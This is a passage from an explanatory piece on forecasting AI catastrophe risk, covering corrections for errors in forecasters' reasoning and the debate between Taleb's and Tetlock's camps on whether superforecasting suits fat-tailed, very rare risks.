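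Allowing for errors in reasoning can raise the smallest published AI forecasts many times over, but it could move the larger ones either way. The superforecasters gave a 0.0001% chance of AI extinction by 2030. If there is a 1% chance that their reasoning is wrong, and a 0.1% chance of extinction in that case, the figure rises to 0.0011%, eleven times as high. The experts gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. If their reasoning has a 30% chance of being wrong, and the risk in that case is 1%, the figure falls to 8.7%.

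These corrections depend on how likely catastrophe is if the reasoning is wrong. Nobody can calculate that probability, and estimating it means choosing a comparison class again. Forecasters may also have already allowed for the chance that their reasoning is wrong, which a physicist's calculation can't do, so correcting their forecasts could count the same doubt twice.

The argument also applies to itself. Even if there is a 90% chance that Ord and colleagues are wrong and readers should take the report's one-in-a-billion figure at face value, the overall chance is still about one in ten million, a hundred times that figure.

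### Taleb and Tetlock on tail risks

Nassim Taleb, a writer and former options trader, doubts that tournaments should be used for extreme risks at all. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) call using superforecasting for such risks a "masquerade". Tournament forecasters predict whether a death toll will exceed some threshold, but the expected harm also depends on how far the toll exceeds it.

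In a power law, the chance of exceeding a toll *K* is proportional to 1/*K*^α, where a smaller α means that enormous tolls are more common. If α is above 1, the expected toll from events beyond the threshold is

*K* × (chance of exceeding *K*) × α/(α − 1)

For a 1% chance of more than a million deaths, this gives 20,000 expected deaths if α is 2 and 110,000 if α is 1.1. If α is 1 or less, as Taleb and his co-authors estimate for pandemics, the expected toll is infinite. Someone could therefore forecast the 1% perfectly and still have little idea of the expected harm. *The Probability Conflation* (Taleb, Richman and colleagues, 2023) adds that even a small error in the probability can correspond to a huge error in the size of the event.

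This problem is less severe for the XPT's AI questions, because the death toll can't exceed the world's population. With eight billion people alive, a 2.13% chance that at least a tenth of them die means between 17 million and 170 million expected deaths. If 0.38 percentage points of that chance are for extinction, the lower figure rises to about 44 million. The upper figure is then about four times the lower, which is a smaller ratio than that between the experts' and superforecasters' probabilities.

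Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, in *False Dichotomy Alert*, reply that their tournaments were meant to help intelligence analysts with questions that would be settled soon, not to measure extreme risks. The organizers chose events that looked between 10% and 90% likely. Better answers to those questions could still provide early warnings of something worse.

They also argue that precaution requires probabilities. Taleb and his co-authors accept that some claims of risk are frivolous, but deciding which ones requires judging how likely the risks are. Otherwise, anyone with a frightening enough story could block a technology, from genetically modified crops to particle colliders.

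The two sides also disagree about whether better probabilities would change decisions. Tetlock and colleagues ask what an American president might have done in late 2019 if the estimated chance of a pandemic had risen tenfold, from 1% to 10%. Taleb and colleagues ask whether anyone would act differently if the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea rose from 15% to 17%, a relative increase of about 13%. Disagreements about the probability of AI catastrophe are closer in size to the tenfold increase.

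The two sides disagree little about the evidence on very small probabilities. Tetlock and colleagues concede that their methods may help less as events become rarer, perhaps eventually not at all, and that nobody knows at what probability they would stop helping. Superforecasters earned their reputation on events with probabilities of 10% to 90%. Their estimate of 2.13% for an AI catastrophe is below that range, and their estimate of 0.01% for one by 2030 is one-thousandth of its lower end.
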